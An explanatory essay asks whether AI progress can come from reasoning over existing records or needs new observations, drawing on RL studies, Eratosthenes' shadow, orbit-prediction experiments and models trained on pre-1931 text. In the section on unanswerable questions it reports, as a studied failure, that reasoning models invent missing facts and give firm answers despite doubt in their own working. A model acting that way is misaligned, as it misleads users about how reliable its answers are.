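# Can AI progress by reasoning alone? Real-world data as a limit on what models can work out

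## The question, and where a model's knowledge comes from

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar products, learn most of what they know from records that people have made, such as books, web pages, scientific papers and computer code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, attributes recent gains increasingly to further training after that first stage and to letting models work longer on each question. These gains raise the question of whether AI systems can keep advancing by reasoning about the information they already have, or whether they need new observations of how the world works. Forecasts of how fast AI will progress depend heavily on the answer.

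Mathematics shows what reasoning can do without observation. A problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős asks how far a + b can exceed n when a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)! exactly, where n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. Two AI systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle, answered it together, and Sothanaphan (2026) wrote up the result in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*. Even when a and b are both well below n, the excess can fall between any two positive multiples of log n, and it does so for infinitely many n. The systems produced the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

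Now suppose a chemist gives the same systems the structure of a compound that no person or animal has ever taken, and asks whether it is safe. They can compare it with thousands of known compounds, notice a chemical group that has damaged livers before, and suggest a cautious first dose. That is useful, but it is still a guess, because the answer depends on what the compound does inside a body, and no record of that exists. Such answers can also take a long time to get. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, gives the example of medicines that slow ageing, where an AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which ones work.

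### What follows from premises, and what someone has to observe

A premise is an assumption that a reasoner starts from without checking it. In a valid deduction, the conclusion must be true if the premises are true, so a reasoner who has the premises needs only time and skill. *Almost all primes are partially regular* (2026) reports that an AI tool called AxiomProver proved a new theorem in number theory and checked the proof in Lean, given only a statement of the claim in ordinary language. The paper's wider argument also relies on deep older theorems, which the mathematicians took as given and AxiomProver did not prove again.

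Does deduction produce new knowledge, or only unpack what the premises already contained? Classical information theory seems to support the second answer. Its data processing inequality shows that processing data never adds information about an unknown fact. If X is the fact, Y is some data that bear on it, and Z is any result computed from Y alone, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y), where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

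Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, think this misses something obvious. Mathematicians learn things by reasoning from axioms. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, reached superhuman strength using only the rules of its games and practice against itself. The classical measures show no gain in either case because they are defined for an observer with unlimited computing power, who would see every consequence of the rules at once. Real observers have limited computing power, so a computation can reveal structure that they could not use before. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of that structure called epiplexity, which is roughly how much pattern an observer with limited computing power can extract from a body of data.

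The truth of the theorem follows from the axioms, so a perfect reasoner would have no uncertainty about it, and more good thinking can bring an imperfect one closer to the answer. But even a perfect reasoner could remain uncertain about the drug. Suppose that all existing records, read perfectly, leave a one in five chance that it causes liver damage. A careless model might put the chance at one in a hundred, and more thought could correct that to one in five. Further thought can't move the estimate closer to yes or no, so somebody has to test the compound in a body, or in cells that stand in for one.

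### Three routes into a model

**Pretraining** is the first stage of training. A developer feeds the model an enormous body of mostly human-made text and other data, and the model learns to predict it piece by piece. Each error leads to a small adjustment of the model's weights, which are the strengths of its internal connections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Nearly all of a model's knowledge of subjects such as chemistry and law comes from pretraining. Its contact with the world is therefore second-hand, since it learns a fact like the boiling point of water from the records of people who measured it.

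Pretraining can therefore give a model any fact that people recorded before the developer collected the data. It can also bring together facts that no single person has read. It cannot supply what nobody recorded, and the stock of recorded data is finite. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue calls the internet a one-time subsidy to AI and estimates that it holds only about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of useful public text. According to the essay, models do worst on subjects that the web covers poorly because the data are private, expensive or were never digitized.

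**Reinforcement learning** is training by trial and error, in which attempts that score well become more likely. The scores can come from people's preferences between answers. For mathematics and programming, developers now rely heavily on a verifier instead, which is a procedure that checks whether an answer is right, such as a proof checker, a suite of software tests or, in principle, an experiment. A verifier compares answers with ground truth, meaning the actual outcome rather than anyone's opinion of it. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the standard form in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The model receives a problem x and writes an answer y. The verifier returns r = 1 if the final answer is correct and r = 0 if not. Training adjusts the model to raise the average of r across problems.

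Here the model receives a stream of verdicts, each carrying at most one bit of information. If the verifier is a computer program, a good enough reasoner could have worked out the verdicts itself, whereas a verdict from an experiment is a new fact about the world. Both kinds matter a good deal, because unchecked output is often wrong. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a Google DeepMind sweep through the Erdős problems in which only 6.5% of 200 graded candidate solutions were meaningfully correct. *SARL* (2026) points out that the method depends on tasks with objective ground truth and automatic checks, which many fields lack.

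Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training teaches a model anything new or only makes it better at showing what it had already learned in pretraining. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. Yue and colleagues compared openly available models before and after reinforcement learning. With one try per problem, the trained models solved more. With tens or hundreds of tries, the original models caught up and then solved more than the trained ones. On one mathematics benchmark, a model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems before the training than after it, at 128 tries. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. The researchers read the original model's reasoning on 25 school-level problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

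Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found a mechanism that would produce such results. They taught a small model to do arithmetic with scrambled symbols by working forwards from the start, backwards from the end, or both ways at random, and then applied reinforcement learning on longer problems. Models that knew one method levelled off at roughly 50% to 60% accuracy. Models that knew both reached 95% or more, mostly by learning which method suited which problem. No third method appeared. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same narrowing in a model with 14 billion weights. The share of problems it solved at least once in 64 tries fell from 0.667 to 0.633, while its single-try score rose. The paper calls this result decisive, which is a strong claim for a small experiment that cost about three dollars.

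*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) offers evidence on the other side. It studied a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to hit a target. After reinforcement learning, the models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, combining familiar steps in arrangements that the training had not contained.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model might get stuck. A common training method compares each attempt at a problem with other attempts at the same problem. Attempt i receives the weight (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε), where rᵢ is its score, r̄ is the group's average score, σ is the spread of the scores and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, every score equals the average, so all the weights are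 zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Training therefore loses the hardest problems, where the model most needs to learn. Cai and colleagues had a teacher from outside the training loop supply worked solutions to only about 20 such borderline problems per round, over three rounds, and then resumed reinforcement learning. On average, success within 256 tries rose by 9.8 percentage points over the original models.

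All these experiments used models far smaller than those the leading companies train, so they do not settle what reinforcement learning does at larger scale. Even if the pessimistic reading is right, models can still prove new theorems by choosing and combining known methods well. The Erdős proof follows a strategy close to earlier work by Erdős and Carl Pomerance, as Sothanaphan notes, but it established something that nobody had proved.

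**Information supplied while the model runs** is the most direct route. A user can paste in this morning's laboratory readings. Developers also connect models to web search and databases of recent facts, which keeps them up to date without repeating pretraining, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Any kind of observation can reach a model this way within seconds of being made, but it doesn't change the model's weights, so it is lost when the session ends unless someone stores it or trains on it later. A model can also write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. This often improves the answer, but unless the model uses a search or another tool along the way, it draws only on information it already has.

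### Quantity, quality and coverage

People who say that AI is short of data can mean different things. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, a September 2026 essay from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three of these meanings and credits the breakdown to Herbie Bradley.

- **Quantity**: the developer needs more of what it already has, such as further encyclopaedia articles of the same sort.
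- **Quality**: the developer has data that teach the right skill, but needs better demonstrations of it. An example is step-by-step expert solutions to hard mathematics problems.
- **Coverage**: the dataset does not contain the skill or fact at all. A model may have seen thousands of finished financial spreadsheets and never a record of someone building one.

The untested drug and the spreadsheet are both coverage problems, but they need different remedies. Plenty of analysts know how to build a financial model, and an AI company can pay them to record themselves doing it. Nobody knows what the drug does in a human body, so the company can't pay anyone for that knowledge. Transformer makes a similar distinction within AI research, where some of the missing data are in people's heads and some depend on studies that nobody has yet run.

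### The two positions

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. According to Transformer, a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, many orders of magnitude less than Waymo needed for its self-driving cars. Higher sample efficiency lets a learner gain more skill from the same data, but it doesn't produce data that was never recorded.

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid acceleration in which AI improves AI software and each improved AI does the next round of research faster, with little growth in computing hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* lists writing code, analysing papers and generating training data among the research tasks that AI systems already help with. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what is counted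 as software progress may come from better data, in which case a software intelligence explosion would depend partly on the supply of good data.

Most people on both sides agree that even a very capable AI would have to wait for some experiments to run, but they disagree about how much else would have to wait.

Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel think AI will need large amounts of real-world experience and recorded expertise to master the skills it lacks. Reed expects that collecting this data and learning how to use it will lengthen an intelligence explosion by several years.

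The other view is that AI companies' own loops can supply what is needed. Forethought expects AI systems working inside a data centre to develop a learning method about as sample-efficient as a person, after which the real-world data for most jobs could be gathered in months. Forethought thinks data shortages would slow this process but not stop it from accelerating.

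## Why correct reasoning fails when the premises are wrong

One limit on how far AI can get by reasoning without data is that a valid argument can't make its own premises true. Suppose an argument has two premises: if the Earth is flat, a ship leaving port will never drop below the horizon, and the Earth is flat. The conclusion is that the ship will never drop below the horizon. A proof checker such as Lean would accept this argument because the conclusion follows from the premises. The conclusion is still false because the Earth isn't flat, and more careful reasoning won't fix that, since the reasoning contains no mistake.

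A false premise affects only the conclusions that depend on it, and some of those turn out true by luck. Someone who believes that whales are fish, and that all fish live in water, can validly conclude that whales live in water. But valid reasoning guarantees a true conclusion only when every premise is true, and a long argument has more premises that could be false. If a conclusion needs ten independent premises, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Checking the logic again doesn't change that figure.

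Sometimes reasoning fails because a premise is missing. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes the example of a dog owner who has a prescription for 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give. For a dog of w kilograms, the dose is 5w milligrams, but the owner never mentioned the dog's weight, so reasoning can't go further until someone weighs the dog. A reasoner who assumes a typical weight of 20 kilograms will get a precise answer, 100 milligrams, which is twice the prescribed dose for a 10-kilogram dog.

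### Thinkism and inherited mistakes

The technology writer Kevin Kelly calls the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems by thought alone "thinkism". His essay *Thinkism*, on the website The Technium, criticizes a scenario in which a smarter-than-human AI works out protein folding in a few hours, emails orders to laboratories, and has the first parts of a new nanotechnology two days later. Kelly replies that nobody could learn how the human body works by reading all the literature and thinking about it, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Experiments on living things also take days, months or years, because cell metabolism takes time. A computer simulation can run faster, but someone still has to check it against real cells.

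Kelly argues that existing records don't contain the answers and that nobody can rush the experiments needed to find them. The time experiments take matters only for questions that existing records can't answer, and the essay gives no way to tell which questions those are. Kelly also accepts that a very capable AI would probably speed science up and would ask questions that no human would ask. So he makes a good case against instant discovery, but he leaves open whether such an AI would need twenty experiments or a thousand to understand ageing.

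David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that a model that learns to imitate human thinking may also learn the mistakes in that thinking. A model trained on human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits living in things, one trained 1,000 years ago in terms of the will of God, and one trained 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. They say people moved past each way of thinking by running experiments and changing their principles to fit the results, and that a model that can't do this becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". Their final example, which assigns quantum mechanics to the thinking of 50 years ago, is weaker because physicists still use quantum mechanics.

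The scores used in reinforcement learning can also introduce mistakes. When human experts grade advice before anyone has acted on it, the model can't learn to prefer a strategy that the experts undervalue. Silver and Sutton want scores based on consequences instead, such as a user's resting heart rate after months of health advice, or a student's exam results.

Silver later gave an extreme version of the argument in a thought experiment about a language model released among people who believe the Earth is flat. The model would learn from flat-Earth textbooks, and if flat-Earth experts also graded its answers, training would push it away from the correct answer whenever it gave that answer by chance. A verifier written by the same experts would do no better, because it would only check answers against their opinion.

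More broadly, Silver believes that dependence on human data fundamentally limits language models, and that the next major advance will come from systems that learn by acting, through trial and error and in simulation. He restated this view in an interview that WIRED published on 27 April 2026, according to *The Shape of the Ask*, an essay about his position. He has also founded a company to pursue it. Fortune (2026) reports that he left Google DeepMind to start the company, Ineffable Intelligence, and that many people considered him one of reinforcement learning's most dogmatic proponents. None of this makes his argument wrong, but the thought experiment doesn't specify what measurements the flat-Earth believers have made, which is an important omission.

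### Two Earths that fit the same shadow

Suppose they have made one measurement. At noon on midsummer's day, the sun is directly overhead at Syene, in southern Egypt, while 800 km to the north it is 7.2 degrees from vertical. The Greek scholar Eratosthenes used a comparison like this to estimate the size of the Earth.

He assumed that the Earth is round and that the sun is very far away, so that its rays arrive parallel. The 7.2 degrees then come from the curve of the ground between the two places. Since 7.2 degrees is one fiftieth of a full circle, the distance round the Earth is 50 × 800 km, or 40,000 km.

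But a flat Earth with a nearby sun fits the measurement exactly as well. In that case, the sun appears off to one side from the northern town because it is above Syene, like a street lamp further down the road. Its height would be 800 km divided by the tangent of 7.2 degrees, or about 6,300 km.

Philosophers call this underdetermination, which means that two or more theories fit all the available data equally well. Studying the single shadow for longer would not show a reasoner which theory is true. The reasoner may prefer a round Earth for other reasons, such as a taste for simple theories, but those reasons are also premises.

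Further north, the two theories no longer give the same angle. At d km from Syene, the angle is 360 × d / 40,000 degrees if the Earth is round. If it is flat, the tangent of the angle is d / 6,333, using the unrounded height of the sun.

| Distance north of Syene | Round Earth, distant sun | Flat Earth, near sun |
|---|---|---|
| 800 km | 7.2° | 7.2° |
| 1,600 km | 14.4° | 14.2° |
| 4,000 km | 36.0° | 32.3° |
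| 7,000 km | 63.0° | 47.9° |

One more measurement at 4,000 km would decide between the two theories, because even a crude instrument can detect a gap of nearly four degrees. A measurement at 1,600 km probably wouldn't, since the predictions there differ by only about a fifth of a degree. New data help only if they come from a place where the theories' predictions differ enough to measure. A good reasoner could come up with both theories, calculate the table and use it to choose 4,000 km over 1,600 km, but it couldn't work out the actual angle without a measurement.

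The same difficulty arises for anything that learns from data. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the no-free-lunch theorem. Loosely, if any pattern at all could have produced the data, no learning method beats any other on average at predicting cases it hasn't seen. A learner succeeds only because it favours some patterns over others and the world happens to contain the ones it favours. This preference, called inductive bias, works like a premise in that it shapes every conclusion the learner draws from limited data.

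### How evidence changes the odds

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a new observation should change a reasoner's beliefs. Write R for the round Earth with a distant sun, F for the flat Earth with a near one, and E for the observation. In odds form, the rule is:

P(R | E) / P(F | E) = [P(R) / P(F)] × [P(E | R) / P(E | F)]

The left side is the odds after the observation. The first bracket is the odds before it. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the observation is under each theory.

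If the flat-Earth believers start at 99 to 1 in favour of F, their odds for R are 1/99. Both theories predict the 7.2-degree shadow equally well, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1/99. Reading a thousand books that repeat the measurement also leaves the odds unchanged, because each book multiplies them by 1.

Then a traveller goes 4,000 km north and measures an angle of 36 degrees, using an instrument whose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The round-Earth model predicted exactly 36 degrees, while the flat-Earth prediction was off by 3.7 standard deviations. The likelihood ratio is e^(3.7²/2), or roughly 1,000. Multiplying the prior odds of 1/99 by 1,000 gives odds of about 10 to 1 in favour of a round Earth, so one reading is enough to reverse a belief held with 99% confidence.

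The traveller's reading would have changed nothing if the believers had started with P(R) = 0, because zero times any likelihood ratio is zero. A language model doesn't usually start at zero, since it gives every possible next word at least a tiny probability. Even if the round Earth began at one in a trillion, four independent readings like the traveller's would bring the odds to about even. A more realistic worry is that the model never generates the theory at all. If it never writes the theory down, it can't work out what the theory predicts or use the evidence for it.

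### Mistakes that existing records can expose

People who believe in a flat Earth would record observations as well as beliefs, in sailors' logs, travel diaries and records of eclipses. If a traveller's diary in the model's training text gave the 36-degree angle, the model could find the mistake without any new observation. Its premises imply an angle of about 32 degrees, so either a premise or the diary is wrong.

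This is the best reply to Silver and Sutton, and it is stronger for real models than for the imaginary one. Real models' training text contains a vast number of measurements, many of them taken to test a theory, and reports of results that nobody can yet explain. A model trained on an expert's mistaken opinion may also have been trained on a report of the experiment that refutes it. The reply requires only that the existing literature contain some unnoticed findings, and how many it contains is a separate question.

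However, a contradiction shows only that at least one premise or record is false, not which one. For example, someone who believes the Earth is flat could keep that belief by supposing that the air bends sunlight just enough to turn 32 degrees into 36.

Good physicists have done much the same. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's 1887 experiment. Physicists then thought that light travelled through an invisible medium called the ether. To test for the Earth's motion through it, Michelson and Morley split a beam of light, sent the halves along perpendicular paths and recombined them. The motion should have caused a small difference in travel time, but they didn't find one. Many physicists, including Michelson, still believed in the ether and supposed that something hid its effects. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through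 the ether shorten in the direction of travel, which would cancel the signal. In 1905 Albert Einstein offered another explanation with the special theory of relativity, 18 years after the anomaly was published.

Those physicists lacked a better premise to replace the old one. In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, says he thinks today's AI lacks the means to produce one. He divides discovery into three kinds of reasoning. Induction finds patterns in data, deduction draws out consequences, and abduction comes up with a new explanation. In his view, AI has mastered induction and is quickly mastering deduction, but has no mechanism for abduction. His main example is general relativity, Einstein's later theory of gravity, because Einstein arrived at it when observations were scarce.

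This counts against the idea that a model will discover new theories simply by getting better at deduction. It also counts against the idea that what models lack is always more data, since Einstein managed with little. A model that could make the same sort of leap might not need much data either, at least until somebody had to test the result.

### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

Researchers can test whether a model learns a deeper pattern in its data. Vafa and colleagues did so with planets. They simulated solar systems using Newton's laws and turned each one into a sequence of positions, recorded at intervals of either a week or six months. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, with 109 million weights on 10 million sequences to predict the next position. Its predictions for solar systems it hadn't seen were nearly perfect, with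 an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits very accurately. Newton explained them with a law of gravity, in which the force between a planet and the sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. To test whether the network had learned this law, the researchers trained it further to output the force on each planet. They supplied the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor.

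They then repeated the exercise with 10,000 solar systems and used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. The program found five different laws of gravity when applied to the network's predictions for five samples of solar systems, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which depends on a single mass and not on distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure found Newton's law every time.

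The network had apparently learned shortcuts that were good enough to predict positions. Something similar happened with Othello, a board game in which players place discs on a grid. Networks trained on lists of moves chose a legal next move about 90% of the time or more. When Vafa and colleagues trained such a network to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one. Many different boards allow the same next moves, and training had not required the network to tell them apart.

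The data may partly explain the failure with gravity. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but that mass almost cancels out of its motion around a much heavier sun, so the planet's path reveals very little about its mass. This can't be the whole explanation, because three of the five formulas left out distance, which the network could have calculated from the positions.

Vafa and colleagues also cite earlier work by Lemos and colleagues, who built Newton's laws of motion into a network's design and did recover his law of gravity from orbital data. This kind of data was enough to find the law when the network had the right premise built in.

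So we can't assume that a model that predicts its data well will discover the laws behind them. That weakens the reply, though probably not by much. The orbit network had never read a physics book, and it had no way to write down a hypothesis, calculate its consequences and compare them with the recorded positions. A large language model with access to a computer can do all of that.

### Questions with a missing premise

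To correct a bad premise, a reasoner must first notice that something is wrong. Kirichenko and colleagues tested a simple version of this ability, recognising when a question can't be answered from the information given. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including some that rest on false assumptions and some about things nobody knows. For mathematics and science, the researchers deleted everything but the final sentence from ordinary test questions. A model might be asked how many apples are left without being told how many there were, and a good response would point out that this information is missing.

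Training models to reason made them worse at this. Two reasoning models, a version of DeepSeek R1 and a model called s1, were on average 24% worse at holding back from answering than the models they were built from. They often invented the missing facts, and sometimes they expressed doubt in their working but gave a firm answer anyway. Letting them think for longer made them more accurate on reasoning problems but generally worse at recognising the unanswerable ones. Larger models did almost no better than smaller ones.

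The usual scoring rule in reinforcement learning, 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, may explain part of this. A guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, while "I can't tell" scores 0, so a model trained this way should always guess. If a wrong answer lost c points, a guess would score p − (1 − p)c on average, which is above 0 only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 3 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

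If the scoring rule is to blame, a model might recognise the gap and answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found signs of this in reasoning models, which could internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but often didn't decline to answer the unsolvable ones. Kirichenko and colleagues are more pessimistic. A carefully written instruction improved their models' behaviour, but they think it doesn't fix an underlying inability to reason about uncertainty.

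The models in these comparisons are old. *AbstentionBench* tested systems such as GPT-4o and o1, which are several generations behind the current ones. A smaller model graded the responses and agreed with human judges only 88% of the time. The 24% drop is best read as a warning about one way of training. It also concerns gaps that a person would spot in seconds. Working out that a widely held scientific belief conflicts with a measurement in an obscure journal is much harder, because nothing in the question indicates that anything is wrong.

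### Models trained only on old text

A closer test would be to give a model only writing from a past period and see whether it could find what people then had wrong. Telling a modern model to pretend it lives in 1914 doesn't work. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) tried this and got unconvincing imitations, with as many as 20% of responses, depending on the model, containing disclaimers such as saying the writer was not familiar with something "as of 1914". Further training on old prose helped, but readers could still tell it from real historical writing. The only method guaranteed to keep out later ideas was to train a model from scratch on old text.

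Several groups now do this. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion weights and was trained on 54 billion tokens, nearly all from books in Harvard's library.

Both groups measured how surprising later history is to their models. A text's surprise is higher when the model gives it a lower probability. Levine and colleagues used nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the New York Times. For Talkie, surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues used 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. For historical models, surprise was higher for events after their cut-off dates, while for Llama-3.1-8B,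 a modern model, it was roughly the same across the whole period.

These results confirm that the cut-offs mostly work. They don't show much about discovery, because no one in 1913 could have worked out the winner of a later election by reasoning alone. A scientific theory is different, since the evidence for it may already be in print. Levine and colleagues quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asking whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity on its own, as Einstein did by 1915. They present this as a question that such models could one day test.

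Talkie was trained on no computer programs, apart from any that slipped past the filters. In a more modest test, researchers gave it a few examples of Python code and asked for new programs. It solved only very simple problems, with one-line programs or small changes to the examples, though success rates rose slowly with model size. In the most interesting case, it received a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This suggests some understanding of what it means to undo an operation.

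The attempt closest to Silver's thought experiment is GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion weights trained on pre-1900 text. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the published description of one version, reports that the developer used reinforcement learning to train that version on experimental results that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain, including radioactive decay and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model has to reason through why its physics fails. This version scored 0.58 on the project's own physics test, and a later one did better.

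That task is easier than the flat-Earth model's, because somebody had already picked out the important anomalies and presented them as contradictions. Physicists in 1900 had to work out for themselves which of many odd results mattered. The dates are also a problem. According to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the project's standard base model had seen some text from after 1900, and the developer trained a separate version without it. A related model, *GPT-1905*, was trained on text up to 1905, which covers Lorentz's theory of the electron but not special relativity, so it would be a natural candidate for the ether problem.

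Modern text is hard to keep out of the training data because libraries add stamps and catalogue notes to old books, and later editors add introductions and footnotes. An earlier version of talkie had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the current one has some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. A few leaked facts make little difference to a test of general knowledge, but a single footnote could give away the answer in a test of whether a model can discover relativity.

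A bigger obstacle is that the models are weak. Luo and colleagues tested them on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions on which guessing would score around 25%. TypewriterLM scored 27.9% and talkie 35.6%, while Qwen3-4B, a modern model smaller than either, scored 51.6%. Some of that gap comes from questions about things nobody knew at the time. When Levine and colleagues removed such questions from their own tests, the difference between talkie and a modern model of the same design roughly halved. But a model that struggles with school science wouldn't discover relativity even if its training text contained all the evidence it needed, so we could learn little from its failure about whether the evidence was there.

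Stronger models may change this. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could gather more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose judging AI systems by whether they can independently rediscover known breakthroughs. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, has similarly suggested testing whether a model challenges what it learned from its training data.

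If a model with a clean cut-off passed such a test without anyone pointing it to the right anomaly, that would be strong evidence that reasoning can correct inherited premises when the records contradict them. Without such records, new observations would still be needed. For example, flat-Earth believers who had never travelled far from Syene would have to send someone north to make them.

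## How much can be worked out from data already in hand

The flat-Earth believers needed a traveller because their only measurement fitted both theories. Scientists and AI companies have far more data, so a good enough reasoner might find many of the answers in what people have already recorded.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about advanced AI, thinks a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more intelligent than any person, could work out much more from the data it has than most people imagine. In *That Alien Message* (2008), he considers one that watches an apple fall through a webcam. He claims that by the third frame it would have thought of general relativity and be seriously considering it, though it might still rank Newton's theory of gravity higher.

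Yudkowsky makes his case with a story. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten and dim in a code, at one bit per second. After about seven weeks, people have 4,194,304 bits, which is less data than a typical phone photograph holds. They notice that the message roughly repeats every 16,384 bits and work out that it is a grid. Some suspect that it shows objects in a world with five dimensions. A second grid arrives ten years later and supports this theory, and a third forces a major correction to their physics. By the fifth grid, the pictures look almost exactly as they expect.

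The story is fiction, and its author chose a message that people could decode, but the argument behind it is mathematical and doesn't depend on the plot.

### Bits and hypotheses

Picking out one hypothesis from many takes little evidence. A yes-or-no answer can halve the list, so choosing one of N equally likely hypotheses takes log₂ N bits. Twenty bits are enough for about a million hypotheses, and 30 for about a billion. A small webcam image, 640 pixels by 480 with three colours at eight bits each, contains about 7.4 million bits.

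Some hypotheses start out more likely than others. Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner uses Solomonoff induction, which treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about what produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. A program of L bits starts with a weight of about 2⁻ᴸ. If general relativity fit in a program of 8,000 bits, about 8,000 bits of relevant evidence would offset its low starting weight. The webcam image contains more than 900 times that many bits.

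Yudkowsky accepts that a single bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Suppose that hypotheses with a combined probability of p predict a 1 and the rest predict a 0. The bit has probability p of being a 1, which would eliminate 1 − p, and probability 1 − p of being a 0, which would eliminate p. The expected amount eliminated is therefore 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. If every hypothesis predicts the same bit, it eliminates nothing. So the number of bits in a video matters much less than the number that the competing hypotheses predict differently.

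Computing power is another obstacle. There are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible strings of 8,000 bits, a number with more than 2,400 digits, and no physical computer could try them all. A reasoner could have enough evidence to identify the right program and still never find it. Yudkowsky offers Solomonoff induction as an upper limit on what anyone could learn from data. He would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence won't come close to it, but he argues that people are so far below the limit that they shouldn't take reassurance from it.

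### Three frames of a falling apple

In a detailed reply, a computational physicist who writes as titotal agrees that a superintelligence would learn a great deal from the first few images. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, markings near its centre shift more than those near its edge, while some vanish on one side and new ones appear on the other. These changes are enough to suggest a solid object in three-dimensional space. A third frame shows that the apple is speeding up.

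After that, each frame adds less. Any three positions at equal intervals fit a constant acceleration exactly, so the fourth frame is the first that can test whether the acceleration is constant. Once a few more frames have confirmed that it is, every serious hypothesis predicts the next thousand. titotal compares those later frames to a 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on, which contains plenty of data but almost no information.

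Constant acceleration also has many possible causes. The camera might be on a spaceship that is speeding up, the ground might pull equally on everything, or objects might simply accelerate when nothing holds them. The shadow 800 km north of Syene likewise fits more than one explanation. Newton's explanation looks extravagant by comparison, because it needs an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple. The video also could not show how gravity changes with distance. One metre higher up, gravity would be weaker by about 3 parts in 10 million under an inverse-square law and about 5 parts in 10 million under an inverse-cube law, and a webcam could detect neither difference.

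A more direct test would be to film two apples and see whether they move towards each other. titotal works out how far they would move, but he forgets to divide the force by the apple's mass, so his acceleration is more than ten times too small. For two apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart, Newton's law gives:

F = Gm₁m₂ / r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

Dividing the force by each apple's mass of 0.1 kg gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. In 10 seconds, each apple would move about 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ metres. If the apples were alone in empty space, they would meet after about 30 hours, whereas titotal estimated five days.

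The correction doesn't change his conclusion. If each pixel covers a millimetre, the apples move about a millionth of a pixel, and a gentle breeze pushes on them more than seven billion times as hard as they pull on each other. Averaging over a huge number of videos would reduce random errors, but titotal points out that two apples side by side may change the airflow between them, and averaging won't remove that effect if it draws them together slightly every time.

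Henry Cavendish measured this kind of attraction in 1798, with equipment he used for nothing else. He hung a rod with a small ball at each end from a thin wire, placed lead balls of about 160 kg nearby, and measured how far their pull twisted the wire. A case around the rod kept out draughts. Because he could move the heavy balls without changing anything else, he knew they caused the twist. According to titotal, intelligence can't replace experiments because somebody has to isolate the variable in question, which rarely happens by accident.

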